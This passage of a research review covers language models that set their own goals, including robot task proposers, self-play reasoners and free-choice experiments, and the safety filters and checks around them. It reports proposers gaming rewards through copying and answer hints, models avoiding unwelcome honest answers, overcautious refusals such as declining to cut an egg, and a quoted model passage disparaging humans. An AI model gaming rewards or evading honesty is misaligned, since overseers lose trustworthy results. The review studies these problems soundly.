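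The filter also caught a smaller share of the unsuitable tasks when the proposing prompt was better. It rejected 94% of them after the unsafe prompt, 85% after the minimal one and 67% after the constitutional one. Five of the 15 unsuitable tasks got through after the constitutional prompt, compared with about one if the filter had still caught 94%. In the ordinary test, where the proposals also came from prompts with the constitution, it rejected 55%. A likely reason is that a model that already has the rules when it proposes tasks leaves out the obvious violations. The rest are violations it failed to recognise, and a second prompt with the same rules will often miss them too. A filter's success on deliberately dangerous proposals is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work on proposals from a model that has been given the rules.

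### What the data taught the robots

AutoRT did not train the language models that proposed the tasks, and their proposals did not depend on which earlier attempts had succeeded. The experimenters later used some of the data AutoRT collected to train a separate network. AutoRT can therefore show whether proposals stay within the intended bounds, but not how training on self-set goals affects an agent's goals.

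The network was RT-1, an earlier Google robot controller. Ahn and colleagues trained it further on an equal mixture of its original data and AutoRT's, then tested it on two skills it was bad at:

| Version of RT-1 | Picking up objects at different heights | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 24 | 1 of 10 |
| With all AutoRT data | 3 of 24 | 3 of 10 |
| With only the human-operated AutoRT data | 0 of 24 | 2 of 10 |

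Chance could easily produce differences this small. Ahn and colleagues call the gains modest and describe the experiment as a sanity check. They explain that varied data is hard to learn from because it contains few examples of each task. The demand for variety also made the proposals harder to filter. They expect better results if the controller and the data collection develop together, with the system looking for skills just beyond the robot's current ability. This is close to what MAGELLAN does with learning progress, and it would bring AutoRT nearer to a full autotelic agent.

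### Writing constitutions from data

Ahn and colleagues warned that prompting a model with rules does not guarantee it will follow them. Two members of the AutoRT team later worked on another weakness, the need for a person to think of the rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, argue that a hand-written constitution can't cover the many rare situations in which a robot might do harm. They generate rules from images instead.

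The process starts with an ordinary photo of a home or office. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule that would prevent the bad ones, for example that a robot must never point a running chainsaw at a living being. Another step merges thousands of such rules, leaving out those that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. Finally, a model looks for a case where a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model changes it to allow the robot to minimise harm.

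Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on the ASIMOV Benchmark, which they built from such scenes, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. The model receives a situation and an instruction, and its score is how often it agrees with people about whether the instruction is undesirable. Their best constitution scored 84.3%, which is barely above the 83.6% that Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved in normal use without any constitution. The two figures measure different things, however. The 84.3% is an average of normal use and an "adversary" mode, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad while still obeying its constitution:

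| Constitution | Normal use | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The generated constitution adds about four points in normal use, though the comparison isn't exact because a model without a constitution has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it breaks a written rule. The constitution helps most when the model's own judgement has been reversed. Long, specific constitutions did best in that case because a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" leaves little to the model's judgement.

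The winning constitution has 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 words. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before using it, but few would read one that long. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters still averaged 82.3%.

Written rules also produce mistaken rejections. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and refused to cut an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg case as a real moral disagreement among people, not a plain error. AutoRT's ban on tasks with living things has the same ambiguity, and its sample answer on watering plants decides the question without explanation.

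### Can newer models apply the rules?

Google DeepMind has since included such tests in its work on robot models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes training the company's robot reasoning model on ASIMOV-style questions. On questions about everyday scenes and injury reports, the model performed about as well as the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes safety as a series of layers, from reasoning about a task before acting to low-level systems that avoid collisions.

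It is easier for a model to agree with people about which instructions are bad than to apply a specific limit to what a camera shows. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark. The leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best models were right only 74% of the time when asked whether a proposed action would make an injury more or less likely, a question closer to what a task filter has to decide.

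Another part of the test resembles AutoRT's embodiment rules. The model receives a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and a picture of several objects, and must point to those the robot can safely handle. An answer counts as a violation if any point lies on a forbidden object. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% across the models. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robot reasoning model on 200 examples that list each object and check it against the rule before answering. It had a lower violation rate than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long.

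In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a separate robot controller. It tests whether the model refuses unsafe commands, recognises tasks that can't be done and asks a person when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) claims significant gains on tests of following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, and reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. These results come from Google DeepMind's own evaluations. The model's official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), bars customers from using it for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, tests like ASIMOV-Agentic evaluate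 a model but don't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

### Watching the action as well as the task

AutoRT's filter never received the scene. The most direct recent evidence on why that matters comes from *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot arm. People wrote the tasks, so the results do not show what the models would propose for themselves. But many of the instructions are the kind a text filter would pass. One asks the robot to put a cup on a coaster when a laptop lies between the two. In another task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it.

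Zhu and colleagues tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Without extra protection, the models' harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, including near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

LEASH, the safeguard from Zhu and colleagues, uses a written policy and a second model, as AutoRT did, but it checks at three points. It checks the instruction before planning starts, each proposed action, and steps that are hard to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each time, the checking model receives the current camera images and outputs a safety score, and the system blocks anything that does not score above a set threshold. If it blocks an action, the planning model has to find another way. Zhu and colleagues used small, fast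 models for the checks because GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, took about 20 seconds per check and a task needed ten or more.

With LEASH, harm fell for all six models, and four of them caused none on the physical robot. This is a strong result, but it rests on only 13 physical tasks. The models largely kept their ability to finish tasks, so the checks did not reduce harm just by blocking everything. Before Zhu and colleagues added the checks, some models were already so cautious when people were near the physical robot that they struggled to complete tasks, although they had handled similar scenes in simulation without trouble.

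## A model that sets itself problems to solve: Absolute Zero

OMNI-EPIC, SIMA 2 and AutoRT all proposed tasks with a model that was not trained further. The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) also trains the model that proposes tasks. One language model writes coding problems and solves them, Python checks its work in both roles, and reinforcement learning on both updates the same weights. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) chose this design in *Absolute Zero* because experts can't write good problems fast enough to keep up with training, and because a system that has overtaken people may have little left to learn from problems they write.

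The "zero" means that this stage of training uses no human-written problems or answers. The model has already learned from a huge amount of human text and code in pretraining.

### Three problems from one program

Every problem starts from a triplet of a program, an input and the output the program gives for it. Suppose the program adds the two smallest numbers in a list. For the input [5, 2, 9] its output is 7. Hiding one part of the triplet gives one of three kinds of problem:

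- *Deduction.* The solver receives the program and the input and predicts the output, 7.
- *Abduction.* The solver receives the program and the output, and looks for an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the answer, so [3, 4] is as good as [5, 2, 9].
- *Induction.* The solver receives several input-output pairs and a short message about the program, and writes a program that fits them. Half of the pairs stay hidden until the check, so a program that merely memorises the visible ones fails.

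For deduction and abduction, the model, as proposer, writes the program and the input, and Python computes the output. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and the message.

OMNI-EPIC's model wrote both a task's description and its test, and the two might not match. AZR mostly avoids this problem because it gets the correct answer by running the program that the solver reads. The exception is the induction message, which may describe the program wrongly.

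Zhao and colleagues supplied a single triplet, built on a function that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model wrote a starting stock of triplets from it, and they note that it could have done so without the example. After that, each round of training runs as follows:

1. *Propose.* The model receives up to six earlier triplets and a prompt for a new problem unlike them. For induction it receives one earlier program instead.
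2. *Validate.* Python runs the proposal. If it passes the checks, it joins the stock that supplies later examples, whether or not it earns any reward.
3. *Solve.* The same model, with a different prompt, attempts the problems, and Python marks each answer right or wrong.
4. *Score the proposal.* The system estimates how often the solver succeeds on the new problem from eight attempts, and computes the proposer's reward from that rate.
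5. *Update.* The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of problem, and makes the better responses more likely.

### What the proposer earns

If the solver's success rate over the eight attempts is s, the proposer receives

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to problems the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it most rewards problems of moderate difficulty. A problem solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, the highest reward available, while one solved four times earns 0.5. Only the risk of eight failures, which earn nothing, keeps the proposer from setting even harder problems.

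To see where this balances, let p be the true probability that the solver succeeds on one attempt. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=(1-p)-(1-p)^8.$$

The first term is the average failure rate. The second removes the cases in which all eight attempts fail, which would otherwise earn a reward of 1.

| True success rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 |
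| 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 9% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 75% | about 0% | 0.25 |

The proposer does best by choosing problems the solver gets right about 26% of the time. With 16 attempts the figure would be about 17%, and with 64 about 6%, because the solver is more likely to succeed at least once on a very hard problem when it has more attempts. The number of attempts therefore affects how hard the model's goals become, as well as how much computing is needed.

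The proposer's reward for problems that the solver always or never solves may not be zero. *Absolute Zero* lists a general penalty of −0.5 for wrong but well-formatted responses, and *CompassPlay* (2026), a later method built on the same training loop, describes the loop as giving these problems a fixed penalty. If that penalty is −0.5, the solver success rate that maximizes the proposer's reward rises to about 30%.

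This reward measures difficulty, although Zhao and colleagues call it a measure of learnability. Like samplers that favour goals of medium difficulty, it can therefore favour tasks that depend on chance, such as predicting a coin toss. A problem whose answer the solver can only guess from four options gets almost the maximum reward.

### What the checks cover

A proposal has to satisfy four conditions:

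- The program must run without an error and return a value. The prompt also asks for programs that finish within ten seconds.
- It may not use any of 15 listed Python modules and functions, including those for random numbers, dates and starting other processes.
- It must give the same output twice in a row, because Python can't mark an answer that keeps changing.
- It must follow the required format.

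A proposal that fails these checks earns −1. The checks work fairly well for deciding whether Python can mark a problem, but they are weaker as a safety barrier. *Absolute Zero* gives shutil, a module for copying and deleting files, as an example of what the filter blocks, but the printed list omits it, along with Python's modules for network connections. The prompt rules out reading files and using the network, but that is only an instruction. Zhao and colleagues recommend outside services for safer execution.

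The determinism check can also miss programs whose output changes between runs. The printed code calls the function twice within one Python process, and Python keeps the order in which it lists a set of words fixed until the process restarts. A program whose output depends on that order could pass the check and still give a different output after a restart.

None of the four conditions concerns a program's purpose. A function that fills in a template for a fraudulent email is deterministic, needs no banned module and makes a valid puzzle. The model would then practise reasoning about it, and the triplet could serve as an example for later proposals. Zhao and colleagues say that they put no constraints on the induction message. The prompt forbids revealing the program in the message, but none of the listed checks enforces this.

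This is a minor worry for a system that only predicts the behaviour of short programs. Solving a puzzle changes nothing outside the computer, and the programs it proposes can't do harm if they run in a properly closed environment. However, Zhao and colleagues suggest later versions that would take feedback from the web or the physical world.

### The gains and where they come from

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, averaged 40.2 across coding and mathematics before this training and 50.4 after it. Its coding score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 and its mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-collected problems, averaged 48.6.

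The ten-point gain looks larger because it is measured from a model that had not yet gone through the usual training to follow instructions. Alibaba's instruction-tuned general model of the same size scores 46.7, only 3.7 points below AZR. Some of the tests are also very small. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the rise from 6.7% to 20% is an increase from two correct answers to six.

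Larger models gained more: 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter version and 13.2 for a 14-billion one. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gained only 3.2.

Training the proposer contributed little of this. In a version based on Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, so the proposer changed only because the two share weights. The average was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they rewarded both. Replacing the earlier triplets in the prompt with a fixed prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8. In *CompassPlay*'s experiments, AZR's difficulty reward also made little difference, scoring 1.9 points higher than a single solver-only run on coding and 0.3 points lower on mathematics. So rewarding the model for the goals it sets, the feature that most distinguishes AZR from earlier systems, seems to account for a small part of its performance.

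### The "uh-oh moment"

In an AZR run on Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning the model wrote before its answer at training step 132 contained what Zhao and colleagues labelled an "uh-oh moment". The text describes a plan for an absurdly convoluted Python function whose output would be very hard to predict, meant to baffle machine learning models and "your peers". The stated aim is to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the text adds that this is for the brains behind the future.

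Most of the passage restates the assignment, although the second half sounds like a machine expressing contempt for people. The proposer's prompt asks for a problem that demands deep reasoning, to be given to a "test subject" as an "I.Q. test". Training then rewards the proposer for problems that the solver, also a machine, usually gets wrong, so "outsmarting intelligent machines" is a grandiose but accurate description of the goal. The "less intelligent humans" appear in neither the prompt nor the reward, so that phrase is the part that needs explaining.

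One sample can't explain why the model wrote such passages. AZR drew 64 proposals of each kind at every step, so by step 132 the run had generated about 25,000. The sampling setting allowed unlikely wordings, and the model's pretraining data presumably included plenty of fiction about scheming computers. Zhao and colleagues mention several such passages but print only one. They don't say how many there were or test the Llama model under the same prompt before AZR training, when it might have written similar things. After writing the printed passage, the model proposed another puzzle and did nothing unusual.

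The evidence of a goal would be stronger if such statements became more common during training, appeared under prompts that didn't mention test subjects, and matched what the model did when it had a choice. Safety tests on models trained this way address part of this. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that this kind of self-play still needs oversight, and they list the lack of a method for managing it safely as a limitation of their work.

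### How the proposed problems change

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied how the problems the model sets itself change over training. They collected 800 deduction problems from different stages of an AZR run and had both the trained model and the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempt each one eight times. Later problems were harder and drew longer answers. The reward should produce this, because a problem that a weak solver gets right a quarter of the time becomes too easy as the solver improves. Zhao and colleagues found that the programs also became more complex and more varied over training, without any reward for either.

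Chae and colleagues then replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Final accuracy on their validation problems fell by 2%. So whether the proposer aims for a 26% or a 50% success rate matters less than one might expect, at least for performance.

They also measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell during self-play, and in the 3-billion-parameter model it fell more slowly when the researchers left the proposer untrained. The proposer's entropy stayed higher than the solver's throughout.

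The trained model did better than the original when each had only a few attempts at a test problem. With many attempts, the original caught up and slightly overtook it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but can't enable it to produce new ones. They tested only one framework and two small models, so their conclusion might not hold for larger models.

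### Proposers that find shortcuts

Several groups have since built systems that train a proposer and a solver together. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) names R-Zero, which also starts without human problems, and Agent0, which extends the approach to tasks with tools. Its main finding about these systems as a whole is that their training tends to collapse.

A proposer trained with reinforcement learning tends to learn shortcuts to its reward. Zhao and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they required some programs to build on earlier ones. The model often wrote a new function that just returned the old function's result. Proposed programs also sometimes contained comments with hints, or variables that revealed the answer. Removing either lowered performance, so the researchers left both in.

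*CompassPlay* tries to reward usefulness instead of difficulty. Training on a problem pushes the solver's weights in some direction, and so does training on a set of reference problems that represent what the developers want. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$r=\frac{\langle g(x),\,g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

Here g(x) is the gradient computed from a verified solution to the proposed problem, and g_ref is the gradient for the reference set. A value near 1 means that practising the new problem would change the solver in much the same way as practising the reference problems. As in AZR, the problem must be one the solver sometimes but not always gets right.

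This approach used 32 mathematics problems as the reference, without ever showing them to the proposer. It beat AZR's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs each, though the mathematics result varied a lot between runs. The design is interesting for setting bounds because people can steer what a proposer invents with 32 examples and no rules.

The method failed on theorem proving because the proposer learned to copy. Its prompt contained a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the reference direction came from the proof of that same theorem, so repeating the theorem with the names changed gave almost perfect alignment. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, whereas with a difficulty reward the share had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed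 from the original suppressed the copying. As with LMA3's example phrases, a detail of the generator's prompt had a large effect on the goals it set.

Similar problems have appeared in other systems. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, where no program can grade the answers. The proposer's reward depends on how much its hints change the other model's output. A third round of training on Llama-3.1-8B collapsed because answers became so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 training pairs. *G-Zero* attributes this partly to increasingly odd hints that had a large measured effect but no longer gave useful guidance. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports rare cases in smaller models where a proposal passed every automatic check but was still poor training material.

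*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) places stricter limits on the mathematical optimisation problems a model sets itself. The proposer must supply code that reproduces the correct value from standard optimisation software. It also gets a higher reward for problems similar to those the solver currently finds moderately difficult, so making problems bigger is not enough to raise its reward.

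### Why the dull checks matter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, asked whether the reward or the filter on proposals keeps AZR-style training stable. Their filter, or "gate", admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They trained models to predict program outputs with the gate on and off, and varied where the rewards came from.

The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for agreement among its own answers. For agreement, the model answered each problem 16 times, and each answer earned the share of the 16 that matched it. If 12 were the same, each of those earned 0.75, right or wrong. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer claimed.

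| Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded by | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 71% | 0.2% |
| Python | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Own claim | Python | not tested | 0.6% |

The model started at about 14%. With the gate, it learned under every reward tested, even when neither role had access to the right answer. Without the gate, every version ended up far worse than the untrained model.

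Solvers collapsed in two ways. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer 16 times, whatever the answer was. A solver rewarded by Python was given more and more programs whose outputs changed between runs, so correct reasoning no longer reliably earned a reward. Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a tiny artificial language where every program outputs one definite number. There, solvers rewarded by Python stayed near their starting level without the gate, but those rewarded for agreement still collapsed.

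When Pu and colleagues let 5% of the failed programs through the gate, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on validation problems held up until they let through a much larger share, so this measure alone would not have revealed the early damage.

Keeping training stable is a much lower standard than keeping goals acceptable, and the gate would admit the fraudulent email template. But everything else in these experiments depends on the gate, and the model has no control over it. *Absolute Zero* lists, among future directions, letting the model learn how to turn its own proposals into valid problems, which would mean training the gate too.

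### An agent that scores its own steps

AZR generates its own problems and uses Python to check the answers, whereas Self-Guide, a system for agents that act in text environments, gets its tasks from people and generates part of its own reward. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model comments on its progress before each action and labels the latest step positive, neutral or negative. During training, the system converts these labels to rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1 and adds them to the environment's reward, which is typically 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

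Like any system that grades its own work, this one can reward failures. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an episode lasts up to 15 steps. An agent that labelled every step of a failed 15-step episode as progress would get a total reward of 1.5, more than the 1 it would get for a success with neutral labels.

Wang and colleagues therefore control how much the labels count. For the first 40 of 100 training steps the comments guide the agent's actions but earn nothing. The weight then rises to full strength by step 50, stays there until step 70 and falls back towards zero by step 80, so that the environment's verdict decides the end of training. With their smallest model, the success rates on WebShop were:

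| Use of the agent's own judgement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0% |
| Comments guide actions, no reward | 49.2% |
| Labels count as reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Labels phased in, never phased out | 53.2% |
| Labels phased in, then out | 56.3% |

Using the labels as reward from the start scored almost ten points lower than not using them as reward at all. Phasing them in later helped because the agent's judgement had improved by then. The schedule works only because the shop independently checks whether the agent bought the right thing. If the agent invented its own errands there, someone would have to write that check.

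## What language models choose when no goal is given

Many of the systems described so far use a language model to propose goals, and that model already has tendencies from its training. In Absolute Zero, for example, the model writes its first puzzles before it has earned any reward. If a model tends to propose certain goals, an autotelic agent that relies on it will probably practise those first. Researchers also have to know these tendencies in advance to tell whether training on self-set goals has changed them.

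### Choosing a potion

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in a game about brewing potions. The human data came from an earlier experiment with 175 participants.

On each turn, the player picks one of six potions as a goal and then selects ingredients in order. If the sequence matches the hidden recipe, the flask fills. Four of the potions need two ingredients and two need four, chosen from four available, so a random guess succeeds one time in 12 for the shorter recipes and one time in 24 for the longer ones. Some recipes share parts, so solving one can help with another.

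The game starts with 12 practice turns on assigned potions, followed by 144 turns in which the player chooses freely. A surprise test then covers all six potions and two new ones whose recipes the player could infer. Participants earned nothing extra for learning recipes.

Five models each played a text version of the game 50 times, with all earlier turns included in the prompt. They were GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning), Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model fine-tuned by other researchers on psychology experiments. The table gives averages. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

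| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in free turns | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in test on the six potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Repeated the previous goal | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Entropy of goals | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

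People spread their choices widely. They solved the recipes gradually, often by testing ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, and then tended to rehearse the potions in cycles.

GPT-5 found one recipe and kept brewing it. In at least half of its runs it got practically all 144 free turns right, so it must have found the recipe during practice or almost immediately afterwards. Its median test score was 17%, which is what a player who knew only one of the six recipes would get. Qwen3 did much the same, but less reliably. A sampler that follows learning progress, like MAGELLAN's, would have dropped the potion once its success rate stopped rising.

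Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as persistent but usually had no recipe to exploit. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, and its success rate was about the same as random guessing. It chose two-ingredient potions about as often as people did, mostly because of which potion happened to be listed first.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It repeated goals about as often as they did and sometimes rehearsed in cycles, though it learned the recipes far better than the average person. Although Centaur was trained on human choices, it switched potions more often than people did and learned little.

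Runs of the same model also varied much less than people did. Across all the measures combined, every model's runs differed more from the most similar person than people differed from each other.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. That label seems harsh, because the prompt describes a game "where you create potions by combining ingredients" and gives no instruction to learn all the recipes, so filling the flask 144 times is a reasonable way to play. But many people also set themselves the goal of working out the other potions, which is the kind of goal an autotelic agent depends on, and these models mostly did not.

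### Changing the prompt

Molinaro and colleagues prompted three of the models to reason for up to 100 words before each choice. All three then brewed correctly more often, but their choice of goals did not reliably become more human-like. GPT-5 became even more fixed on one potion and repeated its previous goal 98% of the time, while Gemini repeated itself less than people do. Qwen3 changed the most, with its entropy rising from 0.20 to 0.73, still far below the human figure.

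Another prompt described the model as a university student taking part in a study for course credit, like the original participants. This hardly changed the behavior of GPT-5 and Qwen3. Gemini rehearsed about ten full cycles of potions per game, compared with two for people.

Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words made little difference to the pattern of choices, although Claude's success rate rose to 45% with the acrobatic moves. The text format does not seem to explain the gap either. GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a web browser, played on a copy of the website people had used and still repeated its previous goal 84% of the time, whether or not its recipe worked.

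In a different game, players filled a net with crabs, fish or octopuses and lost their progress if they switched animals. People tend to stay with a goal too long in this game. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people, GPT-5 persisted longer, and Centaur gave up too early. Claude abandoned its first choice in 10 of 40 runs and never switched a second time. Gemini may have trained on the human data from this game, which are public.

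Molinaro and colleagues conclude that current models are poor substitutes for people in choosing goals, and they caution against using them to measure what people find interesting. They cite OMNI-EPIC as one of the systems that assume models can do this. They add that matching people is not always desirable, but that ignoring how much models differ from people is dangerous.

Because a model in the potion experiment chooses from a menu of six, the results don't show which goals it would invent. LMA3's generator did invent goals, and nearly all of them were recipes. The potion results suggest that this may be partly due to the model itself, not only to the kitchen setting.

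### Agents left running

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no list of options to choose from. Each agent's system prompt contained the line "You have no external task and can do what you want". Its only tools let it save notes to a memory and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. The agent worked in cycles, ending each with a private note that became the input for the next.

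Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, an o3 agent started with how ants find routes and designed an algorithm in which some chemical trails repel ants instead of attracting them. It worked out the math for a small case and wrote a Python simulation. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the code in text and found four bugs. An Opus agent took up the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. It applied the puzzle to its own identity and moved on to theories of consciousness.

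Szeider attributes these patterns to training data and architecture, not to self-awareness. GPT-5, o3 and Opus were consistent, but each model had only three runs, and the sampling settings allowed little randomness. Grok produced three different patterns even at the least random setting.

No agent requested more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is mildly reassuring, but the runs were short and the agents had few ways to affect anything.

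### Free time, with and without tools

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models each write 20 essays on any topic. A language model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common topics were memory and attention. Few essays were informative or instructional, although people mostly use these models for information and instruction.

Each model then had 20 sessions of "free time" of up to ten turns each, with a terminal and web access. The models behaved less alike in these sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical images, such as fractals, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some weaker models got confused by the tools and quit early. More capable models made more tool calls and covered more topics.

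The experimenters also had models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked, because a stated preference may not match behaviour. Several tendencies emerged:

- When the choice was between a short and a long version of the same task, models generally picked the short version more often for dull work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors.
- Nearly all models preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they write when left free over questions that people had posted on Quora, a question-and-answer site.
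- All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

The preference for "free time" questions is hard to interpret because a language model wrote them, and the models being tested may have responded to something in its style. The order of the options also affected choices, as it did for Claude in the potion game. On one set of work tasks, Wang and colleagues estimated Llama 3.3 70B's bias towards the first option at odds of 257 to 1. They corrected for this bias in their preference scores.

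If these tendencies carried over to a goal generator, it would propose too many creative tasks and too few dull ones. Such a generator would suit a household robot poorly, since most useful housework is dull.

Anthropic runs similar tests for its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. *Task Preferences*, part of a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a stronger preference for difficult tasks than any other model tested. It was also the first of six models to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more autonomy. Its favourite tasks included ethical dilemmas, AI introspection and inventing fictional worlds, and its least preferred included harassment, sabotage and propaganda.

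Anthropic also examines what copies of a model discuss with each other when they have no set topic. According to *Section 7*, from the same notes, half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, by contrast, has a section on "spiritual bliss" in such conversations, so these habits can change between versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also warns that the model, when asked about its own situation, often noted that it might answer positively only because training had taught it to.

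### "Do what you want" is an instruction

A prompt can influence what an agent explores even when it leaves the choice open. Szeider's prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", mentions its memory and the cycles in which it exists, and instructs it to "proactively choose what to explore". An agent that then writes about memory and its own existence may just be following these cues. The operator also had an influence. When a Gemini agent sent a message about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent chose emergence as its first topic.

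But the prompt's wording can't fully explain these choices. The essay prompt that Wang and colleagues used mentions neither memory nor existence, yet memory was the most common topic. The available tools matter too, since models that wrote similar essays did different things when given a terminal.

Researchers can separate a model's preference for a task from the effect of its framing by varying only the framing. *Social Priors* (2026) presents the same 60 creative and tedious tasks in several versions. In one version a user needs the result, in another nobody will read it, and in a third the model may choose freely. A ranking of the tasks that held across all the versions would be better evidence of a preference than a ranking from a single prompt.

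Models may also behave differently because they detect a test. Wang and colleagues argue that this matters less in their experiments, because most of the choices have no obvious right answer and the model has to do the task it picks. The second reason, having to do the task, is weaker for models than for people. A person who picks a tedious job gives up time and effort, but it's unclear what a model gives up by sorting another 80 words. Wang and colleagues estimated effort from output length, which they acknowledge may not capture it.

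A model's stated goal may also differ from what it does next. One of Szeider's Gemini agents predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about complex systems, but it began by reading its notes about itself. Identifying the goals an agent pursues therefore requires a record of its actions as well as its stated goals. Because prompts and tools affect the choice of goal, the best test of a goal generator is to run it with the prompt and tools it will have in use.

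### Chosen goals and invented sub-goals

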